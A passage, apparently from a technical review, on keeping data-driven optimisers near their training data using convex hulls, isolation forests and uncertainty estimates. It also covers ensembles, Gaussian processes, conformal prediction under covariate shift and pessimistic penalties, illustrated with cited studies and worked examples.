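The isolation forest led to a better choice than the baseline in 194 of the 210 problems and a worse one in 15. The counts for the hull were 146 and 36.

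A harder standard is the record with the best observed outcome, which a manager could repeat without any model. Shi and colleagues report averages for 21 combinations of function and predictor. The baseline search, which optimises the fitted model within the box, beat the best record in only 3 of them. The search constrained by the hull beat it in 4, and the search constrained by the isolation forest beat it in 12.

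Zhu and Burer ran 37,800 experiments on the same seven functions, varying the sampling rule, the number of records, the noise, the random seed and the type of predictor. For records spread evenly over the allowed region, the table gives the median prediction gap as a multiple of the gap with the box.

| Function | Hull | Isolation forest | Extended hull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beale | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.09 |
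| Griewank | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Peaks | 1.00 | 1.47 | 1.02 |
| Powell | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Qing | 0.61 | 1.20 | 0.41 |
| Quintic | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Rastrigin | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.68 |

The extended hull had the smallest gap on six of the seven functions, and on all seven when the records clustered around the optimum. Isolation forests did worse than the box on two functions under either sampling rule. In individual experiments, the extended hull beat the ordinary one just over 60 per cent of the time, though the most common difference between their gaps was zero.

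The two studies disagree about isolation forests, probably because their data differed. Shi and colleagues drew correlated inputs, which leave large empty corners in the box, and added noise with as much variance as the outcomes. Zhu and Burer drew independent inputs and added much less noise, so the box alone was harder to improve on. They also left out linear regression, which had produced some of the worst baseline results in the earlier study. An engineer whose settings move together will therefore probably gain more from these constraints than one whose records come from a well-spread set of experiments.

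Computing time can also determine which restriction to use. With a neural network as the predictor, a typical search in Zhu and Burer's experiments took 24 seconds with the isolation forest and 0.4 seconds with the extended hull. At 20 inputs, a single run with the isolation forest could take over half an hour, so they left it out. In their 20-input tests, which used one function, the median gap was 9 per cent of the box's median gap with the ordinary hull and 1 per cent with the extended hull.

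### Data centred on the answer

In the study by Shi and colleagues, the records followed a normal distribution centred exactly on the true optimum, so any constraint that kept the search near the middle of the data also kept it near the optimum. Real records are rarely centred this way, because a plant whose operators already ran it around the optimum would have little need of an optimiser.

On the Quintic function, linear regression had an R² of 0.05, so it explained almost none of the variation in the outcome. Yet constraining the search with the isolation forest reduced the average true function value of its recommendation from 3,941 to 47, where lower is better. The best record averaged 236. The regression can hardly account for such a good setting, so most of the improvement must have come from the constraint, which kept the search near the centre.

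As a check, Shi and colleagues generated new datasets of 1,500 records and removed those closest to the optimum. The isolation forest still gave the best choice in 14 of the 21 combinations, compared with 13 before, and its choice now beat the best record in 17. The method therefore doesn't need records right next to the optimum. But the remaining records surrounded the optimum, so staying near the middle of the data was still an advantage.

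The hole was also small when there were many inputs. Its radius was half the square root of the summed variances. If the inputs were independent and equally spread, a hole of that size would remove 22 per cent of the records when there were two inputs, but only about 1 per cent when there were ten. A more demanding test would put the optimum at the edge of the data or beyond it.

Sampling evenly over the whole region, as in the table above, comes closer to a fair test because the records' positions no longer indicate where the optimum is. With even sampling, the ordinary hull reduced the median gap by 0 to 39 per cent, depending on the function. For every constraint, gaps were typically larger than when the records were clustered around the optimum.

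### A smaller gap can mean a worse choice

A tighter constraint usually makes the prediction more reliable, but it can also exclude the best settings. Zhu and Burer simulated a company that sells two similar products and wants to maximise revenue without creating more demand than it can supply. The best price for the cheaper product is at the top of its allowed range. They fitted a quadratic model of demand to 1,000 pairs of prices, and their extended hull included the demands as well as the prices. It cut the median prediction gap by 84 per cent and the excess of true demand over the limit by 89 per cent. But its recommended prices were about 17 times as far from the best ones as the box's were. The paper gives only this ratio, so the box's prices may simply have been very close to the best ones. Zhu and Burer still prefer the extended hull here, arguing that a solution that breaks the limit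 cannot be optimal.

They also set avocado prices for eight regions of the United States, using sales from 2015 to 2022. With prices capped only at 2 dollars, the optimiser chose 2 dollars in seven regions, for a predicted weekly profit of 45.8 million dollars. The prediction fell to 39.5 million with the box, 38.0 million with the hull, 34.4 million with an isolation forest and 32.5 million with the extended hull. Average revenue in comparable weeks was 31.1 million. The last prediction is the most believable, though nobody tested any of these prices. Comparing predicted profit with revenue also understates the predicted gain, because the profit is net of shipping and waste.

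Maragno and colleagues took their food baskets from a World Food Programme planning problem. The optimiser looks for the cheapest nutritious basket with a predicted palatability of at least 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. They calculated the true palatability from a formula, so they could measure the prediction error. With boosted trees, the typical error was about 0.08 on held-out baskets, 0.5 on the optimiser's baskets without a hull, and 0.13 on its baskets with one. An error of 0.5 is half the scale, so the prediction is useless for telling good baskets from bad ones.

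They then enlarged the hull step by step in a simplified version of the problem, with a decision tree as the predictor. The cost fell as ε grew, and the true palatability stayed near 0.5 until ε reached about 0.25, so a small enlargement saved money without harm. The right ε will differ in other problems, and an analyst without a formula for the true outcome would need trials to find it. Zhu and Burer found that enlarging their extended hull nearly always increased the prediction gap but had no consistent effect on the distance to the true optimum.

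### Data with holes and bends

A convex hull can include regions without data, such as holes, gaps between clusters and the inside of bends. In *Obey validity limits of data-driven models*, Schweidtmann, Weber and colleagues (2020) measured the harm this does, using eight artificial datasets with two inputs. They trained a neural network on each dataset and minimised its prediction, first within the convex hull and then within the boundary of a one-class support vector machine.

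The largest difference was on a banana-shaped dataset. The search within the hull ended in the empty space inside the bend, where the network's prediction of −5.2 was off by 8.52. The error within the curved boundary was 0.11. For data in two circular clusters, the error was 3.65 within the hull and 0.01 within the curved boundary. The hull also did badly on a box-shaped dataset with a few noisy outliers, because each outlier stretches the hull. The error there was 2.14, compared with 0.07 for the curved boundary. The two methods did about equally well on three of the eight datasets.

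Schweidtmann and colleagues therefore propose checking the data for holes and separate clusters before choosing the constraint. They use persistent homology, which draws a ball around every record and enlarges all the balls at the same rate. As the balls grow, they merge into larger groups, and rings form and later fill in. A ring that survives over a wide range of ball sizes indicates a real hole, and groups that stay apart over a wide range indicate separate clusters. If the analyst finds either, the support vector machine defines the domain, and otherwise the hull does.

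The rule has a serious gap, because persistent homology does not detect bends. The banana-shaped data looked much the same as the solid shapes in that analysis, so the rule would choose the hull for the dataset where the hull did worst. Schweidtmann and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis can reveal only some of the cases in which the hull is unsuitable. Using the curved boundary from the start would avoid this error but make the search harder. Their more compact formulation of that search solved every two-input problem in under a second. They also found several long-lasting holes and a separate cluster in about 9,000 records with 20 inputs from an Italian sulphur plant, so the hull can be unsuitable for real data as well as artificial data.

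### Does the hull mean anything in high dimensions?

A more basic objection is that the hull is the wrong standard when there are many inputs. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, cite a theorem about points spread evenly in a ball with d dimensions. As d grows, a new point almost surely falls outside the hull of the earlier ones unless there are more than about

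2^(d/2) / d

of them. This is about 670,000 points for 50 dimensions and 11 trillion for 100. The reason is that most of the volume lies near the surface, a point that *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had also made. The outer tenth of the radius contains 19 per cent of a disc's area, but 88 per cent of the volume of a ball with 20 dimensions.

The theorem describes a limit, and real data can need even more records at moderate dimensions. Balestriero and colleagues projected 50,000 images of handwritten digits onto random directions and checked how many new images fell inside the hull. The share was 83 per cent with 10 directions, 12 per cent with 20 and almost zero with 30. Because image classifiers still work very well on new images, Balestriero and colleagues conclude that hull membership is a poor guide to accuracy.

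The relevant dimension is that of the smallest flat space that contains the data. A hundred sensor readings that are all exact linear combinations of four quantities behave like four inputs. But if the records follow a single curve that bends through a hundred dimensions, their hull has a hundred dimensions, even though one number is enough to specify a position on the curve.

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that the hull should be computed in that simpler description. He trained networks to classify digits and small photographs, then used another network to compress the 128 values in their last hidden layer. Four to eight numbers were enough to preserve classification accuracy. When the hull of the training images was computed from those numbers, the great majority of new images lay inside it.

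*Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models* (2021) had already objected to this type of argument, because a model has to extrapolate when an image lies outside the hull in the space where the model works, even if the image lies inside the hull in some other space. *Over-parameterization* (2022) adds that new images lie outside the hull even in a feature space with 64 dimensions, though only by a limited distance. Compression can also hide the fact that a point lies outside the hull. Balestriero and colleagues applied eight popular compression methods to the corners of a high-dimensional cube. No corner lies in the hull of the others, but many appeared to in the resulting plots.

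Bonnasse-Gahot found that closeness to the training data predicted accuracy better than hull membership did, which is the more useful result for choosing settings. Ordinary new inputs may lie just outside the hull and still have records nearby, while an optimiser can go much further. This favours limits based on distance or density over a strict hull, and supports enlarging the hull a little when there are many input variables. *Improved uncertainty quantification for neural networks with Bayesian last layer* (2023) considers using the distance to the hull as a graded measure, but each calculation is an optimisation problem that grows with the number of records. The paper proposes a measure that takes less computation, based on combinations of records whose weights add up to one but may be negative.

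All such combinations form the affine hull, the flat space through the records. *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (2024) uses it to distinguish two ways of leaving the convex hull. If a plant has always run between 180 and 195 degrees at a pressure of exactly 5 bar, then 200 degrees at 5 bar is outside the convex hull but inside the affine hull. A setting of 190 degrees at 6 bar is outside both, and the paper calls a prediction there hyperpolation. The records show a trend with temperature but contain nothing about the effect of pressure. An enlarged hull allows the same step in every direction, whether or not the records vary in that direction, so an engineer may want to fix any input that has never varied.

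Going well outside the data is provably safe for some functions. *Into the danger zone* (Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang, 2026) shows this for holomorphic functions, which are smooth enough to extend to complex numbers. If the records are spread evenly at random over a box, the error over a larger box falls steadily as records accumulate. The guarantee covers the worst input in the larger box, so it would also cover one that an optimiser selects.

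The smoother the function is, the further the box can be extended. In one version of the theorem, a measure of the function's total sensitivity to its inputs must be below 0.36 of a fixed allowance to extend every side by 10 per cent, and below 0.06 of it to extend every side by 50 per cent. The box can be extended much further along inputs to which the function is less sensitive. An engineer who knows the governing equations may be able to show that a process is this smooth, but plant records alone cannot establish it. Plant records are also rarely spread evenly over a box.

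## Predictive uncertainty and its reliability away from the data

Limits on the inputs keep a search near the records, but they don't estimate how wrong a prediction might be. An engineer who sees a predicted yield of 86 per cent also needs to know whether to expect 85 to 87 or 70 to 100. Several kinds of model return such a range with each prediction. The range helps the engineer judge a recommendation only if it widens where the predictor's errors grow, which is hardest to ensure outside the data.

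### Noise and lack of knowledge

Aleatoric uncertainty is the variation in the outcome that remains when the relation between settings and outcome is known, such as the difference between batches run at identical settings. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data or knowledge, and more records could reduce it. The division depends on what the plant measures. If humidity affects the yield but nobody records it, its effect counts as aleatoric uncertainty, and reducing it would take a humidity sensor rather than more records of the same kind.

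An ensemble, a group of predictors trained separately on the same task, can estimate both. Mohammadi, Krysander and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Diagnosis of Industrial Systems*, use networks that each return a mean μₘ and a noise variance σₘ². To learn the noise variance, training minimises the average over the records of

(y − μ)² / (2σ²) + ½ log σ².

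The fraction penalises errors that are large compared with the stated noise, and the logarithm penalises overstating the noise. If μ̄ is the average of the networks' predictions, the ensemble's variance is

total variance = average of σₘ² + average of (μₘ − μ̄)².

The average noise variance estimates the aleatoric part, and the disagreement between the networks estimates the epistemic part. The total is the variance of an outcome produced by picking one network at random and then drawing from its normal distribution.

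Suppose five networks all estimate a noise variance of 4. At a familiar setting they predict yields of 83, 84, 84, 84 and 85, so the variance due to their disagreement is 0.4 and the total variance is 4.4, a standard deviation of 2.1 points. At an untried setting they predict 78, 82, 84, 90 and 96, which raises the disagreement to 40 and the total to 44, a standard deviation of 6.6 points. An engineer who wants the average yield over many batches can ignore the noise, which averages out, but not the disagreement. An engineer who must deliver a single batch to specification needs the total variance.

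Mohammadi and colleagues illustrate the split between noise and disagreement with ten networks trained on noisy values of x³ between −2 and 2. The noise term follows the scatter of the data inside that range, and the networks' disagreement grows outside it. The networks also predict the noise term, so its value at an untried setting is an extrapolation too.

### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process gives a variance by formula:

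s²(x) = K(x, x) − kᵀ(G + σ²I)⁻¹k.

Here K(x, x) is the variance before any data, k contains the kernel's values between x and each record, G contains its values between every pair of records, σ² is the noise variance, and I is the identity matrix. Near the records, the subtracted term is large and the variance is small. As x moves away from them, every entry of k falls to zero and the variance rises to its maximum, K(x, x), which the analyst set or fitted beforehand.

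This formula does not include the recorded outcomes, so with a fixed kernel the variance would be the same whatever they were. It measures distance from the records, much as a density estimate does. The outcomes affect the variance only when the analyst uses them to fit the kernel's constants, including the length scale.

The stirred-tank example shows how much the length scale matters. Its four records run from 1 to 4 minutes, and the true conversion at 8 minutes is 80 per cent. The table gives the predictions of three Gaussian processes, each with a prior mean of 52.5 and the prior standard deviation that makes the records most probable.

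| Length scale (minutes) | Prediction at 8 minutes (%) | 95 per cent interval (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5 | 26 to 79 |
| 2 | 61.2 | 15 to 108 |
| 4 | 103.9 | 53 to 155 |

The records are at most 2.6 times as probable under one of these models as under another, so they are weak evidence for choosing between them. Yet the shortest length scale gives an interval that just misses the true value, and the other two give intervals that include impossible conversions. Analysts usually pick the best-fitting length scale and then compute intervals as if they knew it exactly.

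Prediction errors don't always grow with distance from the training data. *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures* (2025) compares five methods trained on one part of the input space and tested on the rest. The largest error was not at the point furthest from the data, but the uncertainty of every method except the ensemble depended simply on distance. The ensemble's uncertainty followed the errors better, though it was overconfident at the border of the data. The paper still ranks an exact Gaussian process first overall for both accuracy and uncertainty.

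### Deep ensembles and Bayesian networks

*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) proposed estimating uncertainty from the disagreement among a group of neural networks, called an ensemble. Researchers had long used ensembles to improve accuracy. The networks usually have the same architecture and training data, but they start from different random weights and process the records in a different order. They are all trained to fit the records, so they agree there. Elsewhere their predictions depend more on the random differences and should spread apart. The estimate is rough in small ensembles. With five networks and normally distributed predictions, the estimated standard deviation is typically off by about a third.

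A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights, called the posterior, instead of a single set of weights. Each draw from the posterior gives one network, and the variance split applies to these draws as it does to an ensemble. Nobody can compute the posterior exactly for a network of useful size, so analysts approximate it. Monte Carlo dropout switches off random units at prediction time and repeats the prediction. Mean-field variational inference treats each weight as an independent normal variable. Langevin sampling adds noise to the training steps and collects the weights it passes through.

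*Towards Intrinsically Calibrated Uncertainty Quantification in Industrial Data-Driven Models via Diffusion Sampler* (Ma, Le Ny and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods on a simulated penicillin process and a real ammonia plant. The table shows the calibration error, the average difference between the share of outcomes an interval should contain and the share it does contain. Each method that combines several models used 64 models.

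| Method | Penicillin simulation | Ammonia plant |
|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.065 | 0.023 |
| Mean-field inference | 0.049 | 0.091 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.142 | 0.106 |
| Langevin sampling | 0.204 | 0.020 |
| Single model with learned noise | 0.133 | 0.032 |

Langevin sampling was the worst of the five on one process and the best on the other, while the ensemble came second on both. On the ammonia data, dropout and mean-field inference were less well calibrated than a single model that ignores epistemic uncertainty. Ma and colleagues explain that these two methods assume too simple a shape for the posterior, so they miss some of the networks that fit the data. Their own sampler starts every path from the same point and learns to steer its random steps towards the posterior. It had the lowest error on the penicillin process, 0.043. All these tests used later records from the same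 processes, so they don't show how the methods would perform at settings chosen by an optimiser.

### When the members share an error

Disagreement cannot reveal an error that all the members have in common. Suppose member m predicts

μₘ = f + b + eₘ,

where f is the true outcome, b an error that every member shares and eₘ that member's own error. Subtracting the ensemble's average removes both f and b. The disagreement therefore measures only the spread of the eₘ, however large b is.

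Ensemble members with the same architecture can easily share an error because they extrapolate in the same way. The curve x³ has a slope of 12 at x = 2. Ten ReLU networks trained up to that point might all continue in a straight line with that slope and predict 20 at x = 3, where the true value is 27. They would agree almost exactly and all be wrong by about 7. Dake and colleagues' twenty networks also agreed closely, even though the recommended settings were poor. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), on engineering simulations, warns that an ensemble does not explicitly compare new inputs with the training inputs. The engineer has to test whether its members disagree on unfamiliar inputs.

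*Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) describes an ensemble of ten networks that models car-bumper crashes. The networks were too similar to give reliable uncertainty estimates, even on ordinary held-out simulations. Nine of them had average errors between 2.45 and 2.50 per cent. The ensemble was about twice as accurate as a network with dropout, but its 95 per cent bands contained the true values only 42.2 per cent of the time on average, and 5 per cent in the worst of five test runs.

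Disagreement can even shrink as the error grows. In *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials*, Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained networks to predict the energy of carbon atoms in diamond, graphite and graphene. They built four ensembles of 100 networks each, varying the training data in one, the starting weights in another, the units switched off by dropout in the third, and the point in training at which the weights were saved in the fourth. They then stretched and compressed the simulated crystals by 10 to 20 per cent, well beyond the training data. In all four ensembles and all three materials, the disagreement rose at first, but more slowly than the error, then levelled off or fell while the error kept growing. A more modern graph network was also overconfident, and in some cases its disagreement levelled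 off too.

The cause is still unclear. These networks use tanh units, which level off for large inputs, so the members might all stop responding to further change. Kurniawan and colleagues found that the units had levelled off in the most compressed graphene, but also near the crystal's normal size, within the training data. Raising the dropout rate widened the intervals, but at a rate of 80 per cent the network could no longer learn the shape of the curve. Kurniawan and colleagues conclude that disagreement can show that a model is extrapolating, but not how far. An optimiser that accepts any setting with low disagreement could therefore choose one very far from the data, where the disagreement has fallen again.

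### From Alcator C-Mod to SPARC

Results from nuclear fusion are more encouraging. A tokamak confines hot plasma in a ring with magnetic fields, and a tall, narrow plasma can drift up or down into the wall. In *Physics Attention Transformer Surrogate for Rapid Vertical Instability Growth Rate Prediction*, Kumar, Clauser and colleagues (2026) trained five networks to predict how fast this drift grows. The cases came from experiments on the Alcator C-Mod tokamak and simulations of a newer one, SPARC. A slower physics program calculated the growth rates treated as correct for both, so the errors measure how far the networks' predictions differ from that program's results rather than from experiments.

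| Test cases | Calibration error | Coverage of 90 per cent intervals (%) | Coverage of 95 per cent intervals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alcator C-Mod | 0.031 | 89.2 | 94.1 |
| SPARC | 0.047 | 86.8 | 92.3 |
| SPARC, extreme plasma shapes or pressures | 0.089 | 81.4 | 88.7 |

The intervals widened in the extreme cases, but not enough. The 90 per cent intervals missed the true value almost twice as often as they should. The disagreement still helped to rank the predictions by reliability. The average error was 3.1 per second in the quarter of test cases with the least disagreement and 18.3 in the quarter with the most.

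The training data for the ensemble in this table apparently included simulated SPARC cases, so the figures don't show how a model performs on a machine absent from its training data. Kumar and colleagues tested that separately by training only on C-Mod. On SPARC cases whose main parameters overlapped with C-Mod's, the average error was 18.7 per second, compared with 8.1 after training on both machines. The average disagreement rose from 7.6 to 24.3, proportionally more than the error. A rule that flags any case with more than twice the usual disagreement flagged 67 per cent of these SPARC cases, compared with 12 per cent after joint training. The rule is therefore useful for detecting a change of machine, though it missed a third of the cases from the new one.

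### Ensemble disagreement and input tests compared

Disagreement and resemblance tests miss different things. A one-class support vector machine draws its boundary using all the inputs, whether or not they affect the outcome. An ensemble responds only to patterns it has learned, and Mohammadi and colleagues point out that its members may not disagree at all when an input that hardly mattered in training takes an unusual value. The support vector machine works less well when there are many inputs, because the records become sparse and the distances between them less informative.

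Mohammadi and colleagues compared the two in fault diagnosis, where a system raises an alarm if a sensor reading differs too much from its prediction. Readings taken in unfamiliar conditions can cause false alarms, so the system ignores those readings. The table gives an overall measure of diagnostic error for each way of detecting unfamiliar conditions.

| System | No check (%) | Ensemble disagreement (%) | Support vector machine (%) |
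|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated pair of water tanks | 3.50 | 1.13 | 0.94 |
| Exhaust treatment in a heavy truck | 3.27 | 2.90 | 2.51 |
| Air path of a petrol engine | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.95 |

The support vector machine did better on the tanks and the truck, but on the engine, which has many inputs, it did worse than no check. On this evidence, neither method can replace the other. They fail in different cases, so an engineer judging a recommendation has reason to run both.

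### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction can turn any of these models' predictions into intervals with a guaranteed coverage, under one main assumption. The split version works as follows for a 90 per cent interval:

1. Divide the records at random into a training set and a calibration set of, say, 99 records.
2. Fit the predictor to the training set only.
3. For each calibration record, compute a score, such as the absolute error |y − f̂(x)|.
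4. Sort the scores and call the 90th smallest q.
5. For a new input x, report the interval from f̂(x) − q to f̂(x) + q.

The guarantee assumes that the new record arises in the same way as the calibration records. Statisticians call this assumption exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the records is equally probable. The new record's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it is among the lowest 90 at least 90 per cent of the time, and whenever it is, the interval contains the outcome. The guarantee holds even if the predictor is poor, although q will then be larger.

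With this score, every interval has the same width. Dividing the error by an ensemble's or Gaussian process's standard deviation gives wider intervals where the predicted uncertainty is higher. Either way, the guaranteed coverage is an average over inputs. If full-load hours make up 5 per cent of a plant's records, 90 per cent intervals could miss the outcome in every one of those hours and still cover 90 per cent of outcomes overall.

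### Why an optimised input breaks the guarantee

The optimiser picks an input because its prediction is high, so that input is not selected in the same way as the calibration records. In the earlier example, 1,000 equally good settings have predictions with independent errors and a standard deviation of 2 points. If outcomes are free of noise, the 90 per cent interval is about ±3.3 points and contains the true yield at about 900 of the settings. But the highest prediction is on average 6.5 points too high. Its interval contains the true yield only if none of the 1,000 predictions is more than 3.3 points too high, and about 50 of them are. Coverage at the setting the optimiser picks is therefore practically zero, even if every setting is familiar.

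*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) introduced a repair for cases where the new inputs follow a different distribution from the old ones. It gives each calibration record the weight

w(x) = q(x) / p(x),

where p is the density of the recorded inputs and q now stands for the density of the new ones. Suppose full load makes up 10 per cent of the records but half of next year's hours. Each full-load record then has a weight of 5 and every other record a weight of 0.56. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that these weights restore the coverage if the ratio is known. The new input has a weight too, which the method assigns to an infinitely large score because the outcome is still unknown.

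If that weight exceeds 10 per cent of the total, a 90 per cent interval becomes infinitely wide. With 99 calibration records whose weights average 1, this happens for any input that is more than 11 times as common among the new inputs as among the old. Uneven weights also reduce the effective number of records, and *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) notes that the actual coverage then varies more from one calibration set to the next. A common rule of thumb estimates the effective number as the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares. If 10 of 1,000 records have a weight of 90 and the rest have a weight of 0.1, the effective number is about 12.

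### Guarantees for designed inputs

Ordinary reweighting doesn't cover feedback covariate shift, where the new inputs depend on the training records, so Fannjiang and colleagues extended the method. For each possible outcome of the designed input, their procedure adds that input and outcome to the records and leaves out one original record at a time. Each time, it refits the predictor and weights the omitted record according to how likely the design procedure would then have been to propose that record's input. The interval consists of the outcomes whose scores are not unusually large under these weights.

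This normally requires a new fit for every record and every possible outcome, but linear models with a penalty on coefficient size and Gaussian processes need only one fit per record plus one more. When data are plentiful, it is simpler to hold some records out of the predictor's fitting. The held-out records are independent of the design the predictor leads to, so ordinary reweighting works on them.

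Both routes require the design procedure to draw inputs at random from a known distribution, and only from regions where the recorded inputs had some probability of occurring. An optimiser that always returns the single best setting fails the second requirement when settings are continuous, because any exact setting had zero probability of being recorded. Fannjiang and colleagues instead draw designs with probability proportional to exp(λ f̂(x)), so a larger λ favours high predictions more strongly.

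They tested this on 8,192 variants of a fluorescent protein, all measured by another laboratory, using predictors trained on 96 to 384 of them. The 90 per cent intervals contained the true value about 90 per cent of the time, and never more than 92.4 per cent of the time for blue fluorescence. With few records and a large λ, however, many intervals spanned the entire range of brightness. In a second test, on proteins from the shell of a virus, the method gave over 17 per cent of designs an infinite interval at the largest λ and hardly any at moderate values. A designer who gets an infinite interval at least knows that the records cannot support the prediction. Fannjiang and colleagues suggest using the intervals to choose λ. For red fluorescence, predicted brightness kept rising with λ, but beyond λ = 2 the designs' intervals became less likely to lie wholly above the brightness of a known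 parent protein.

### Candidates outside the training range

Choi (2026), in *Conformal Candidate Certification for Offline Model-Based Optimization*, applies reweighting to candidates that any optimiser has proposed. The method computes a lower limit for each candidate's outcome,

lower limit = μ(x) − q·s(x),

where μ is the prediction, s the model's standard deviation and q the weighted 90 per cent point of the calibration scores (μ − y)/s. It certifies the candidate if the lower limit reaches a target. To obtain the weights, Choi assumes that the optimiser proposes inputs in proportion to p(x)·exp(f̂(x)/T), where the temperature T plays the role of 1/λ. The weights are then proportional to exp(f̂(x)/T), and nobody has to estimate a density.

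Choi proves that the limit holds at least 90 per cent of the time for a new candidate if the weights are the true density ratios and have an upper bound. The guarantee also requires that the optimiser has not used the calibration records. It does not extend to the certified candidates as a group. If 1,000 candidates all fall short of the target, limits that are right 90 per cent of the time could still certify 100 of them, all wrongly. Choi suggests adding a separate procedure to control the share of false certifications.

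The theorem also requires the candidates to lie where the recorded inputs could have occurred. Choi's experiment does not meet this condition, because the training inputs run from −1.5 to 1.5 and the candidates from 1.55 to 3.0. This makes p zero at every candidate, so the density ratio does not exist. The optimiser never proposes an input in the training range, so calibration records from that range would have a true weight of zero. All the weight would go to the infinite score, and the correct lower limit would be minus infinity for every candidate. Choi's formula gives finite limits because it assigns positive weights everywhere, even where its assumption about the optimiser is false.

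The method nevertheless did well in this experiment. Its limits held for 99.0 per cent of candidates, compared with 41.6 per cent for unweighted conformal prediction. It certified 16.7 per cent of the candidates, and only 0.4 per cent of those missed the target, compared with 59 per cent of all candidates. But a limit of minus infinity always counts as correct, so the high coverage partly reflects candidates for which the method can give no useful limit. Choi also gave the method the true temperature, because estimating it from the validation records made most of the limits useless.

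Choi also wrote the standard deviation s as a formula rather than obtaining it from a fitted model. The formula has a bump centred at 2.60, and the predictor's main overestimate, also written in by Choi, is centred at 2.58, so s rises almost exactly where a warning is needed. An ensemble whose disagreement levels off or falls as its error grows, like those of Kurniawan and colleagues, would not give that warning, and the theorem does not protect against a missing warning outside the training range.

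## Lowering predictions where the model is unsure

An uncertainty estimate can guide the search as well as judge its result. Instead of the highest prediction, the optimiser looks for the highest penalised prediction:

x̂ = the allowed settings x with the largest f̂(x) − k·u(x).

Here u(x) measures the uncertainty of the prediction at x, and k sets the size of the penalty. Under this approach, known as pessimism, an unfamiliar setting can still be chosen if its prediction is high enough to make up for the penalty.

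Suppose five models predict a plant's daily profit in thousands of dollars. For a familiar setting they predict 79, 80, 81, 82 and 83, and for a new one they predict 60, 88, 95, 102 and 110. The table uses the sample standard deviation of the five predictions as u.

| Setting | Mean | Spread | Score with k = 0.5 | Score with k = 1 | Score with k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 81 | 1.6 | 80.2 | 79.4 | 77.8 |
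| New | 91 | 19.2 | 81.4 | 71.8 | 52.7 |

Without a penalty, the new setting scores 10 higher than the familiar one. With k = 1 it scores almost 8 lower, and the two are equal at a k of about 0.57. Ranking the settings by their lowest prediction also puts the familiar one first, with 79 against 60.

An engineer who runs the familiar setting should still expect a profit of about 81, not the penalised score of 79.4, because that score is not a forecast. Smith and Winkler's correction, by contrast, is meant to give the most accurate estimate of each option's value.

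Pessimism suits a decision that nobody can revise. When trials are possible, many search methods add the uncertainty to the prediction instead of subtracting it, because a trial at an uncertain setting is more informative. With k = −1, the new setting would win by 110 to 83. Kim and colleagues describe online methods as seeking out uncertainty to reduce it, and offline methods as avoiding it.

### The guarantee

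If the error of the predictor is never larger than u(x) at any allowed setting, then with k = 1

f(x̂) ≥ f̂(x̂) − u(x̂) ≥ f̂(x⋆) − u(x⋆) ≥ f(x⋆) − 2u(x⋆).

The first and last steps apply the error bound at x̂ and at the true best settings x⋆. The middle step holds because x̂ has the highest penalised score. The shortfall is therefore at most 2u(x⋆). *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (2026) proves a bound of the same form for objectives that measure risk rather than the average outcome.

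By the same reasoning, the shortfall without the penalty is at most u(x⋆) + u(x̂). If u is 3 at the best settings and 20 at the recommended ones, the shortfall could be as large as 23. With the penalty, it is at most 6, however large u is elsewhere.

The argument also holds with any other setting in place of x⋆. Suppose the best settings would earn 90 but have a u of 15, while a well-documented alternative would earn 86 with a u of 2. Comparing with the alternative guarantees earnings of at least 82, up from 60 when comparing with the best settings.

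Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, split the loss into parts. One part, which they call spurious correlation, arises when a poor option looks good by chance in the data, much as in the optimizer's curse. A valid penalty removes this part. Another part, intrinsic uncertainty, arises because the data contain too little information about the best option. For a class of linear problems, they proved that no method can avoid this part in the worst case. They also proved that the loss under pessimism is within a factor of the best possible, where the factor depends on the size of the problem.

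### A valid bound on the error

The guarantee holds only if u bounds the error. *Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using ℓp Confidence Sets* (2022) shows that the penalised prediction must not exceed the true outcome at any option, because the optimiser would find the exceptions. Underestimates matter only at the best option.

An ordinary interval for one prediction is too narrow to cover many predictions at once. If errors are normal, covering all 1,000 independent predictions with 95 per cent probability requires a penalty of about 3.9 standard deviations, compared with 1.6 for a single prediction.

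Ensemble disagreement does not bound the prediction error, because the models can all be wrong in the same direction. If the five models had predicted 97, 98, 99, 100 and 101 for a setting that actually earns 70, its penalised score would be 97.4 and it would easily rank first.

A bound can also be valid but far too wide. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) studies choosing among separate options, each with its own past outcomes, and uses a penalty that shrinks as the number of outcomes grows. One such penalty comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the range of possible outcomes. For 100 outcomes on a scale from 0 to 100, it gives a 95 per cent margin of 13.6 points. Bernstein's inequality also uses the variance, and gives a margin of about 1.8 points if the standard deviation is 2. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive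 Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) calls the Hoeffding version overly pessimistic because it ignores the variance. The guaranteed limit on the shortfall is twice the margin, so it is 27 points with Hoeffding's inequality and less than 4 with Bernstein's.

### Coverage of the best settings

The guarantee is also weak unless u is small at x⋆. That depends on coverage, meaning how well the records support predictions at the inputs that matter. How rarely the poor options occur doesn't matter as long as the records include the best option often enough. If they never include it, a valid u may be so large at x⋆ that pessimism selects another option.

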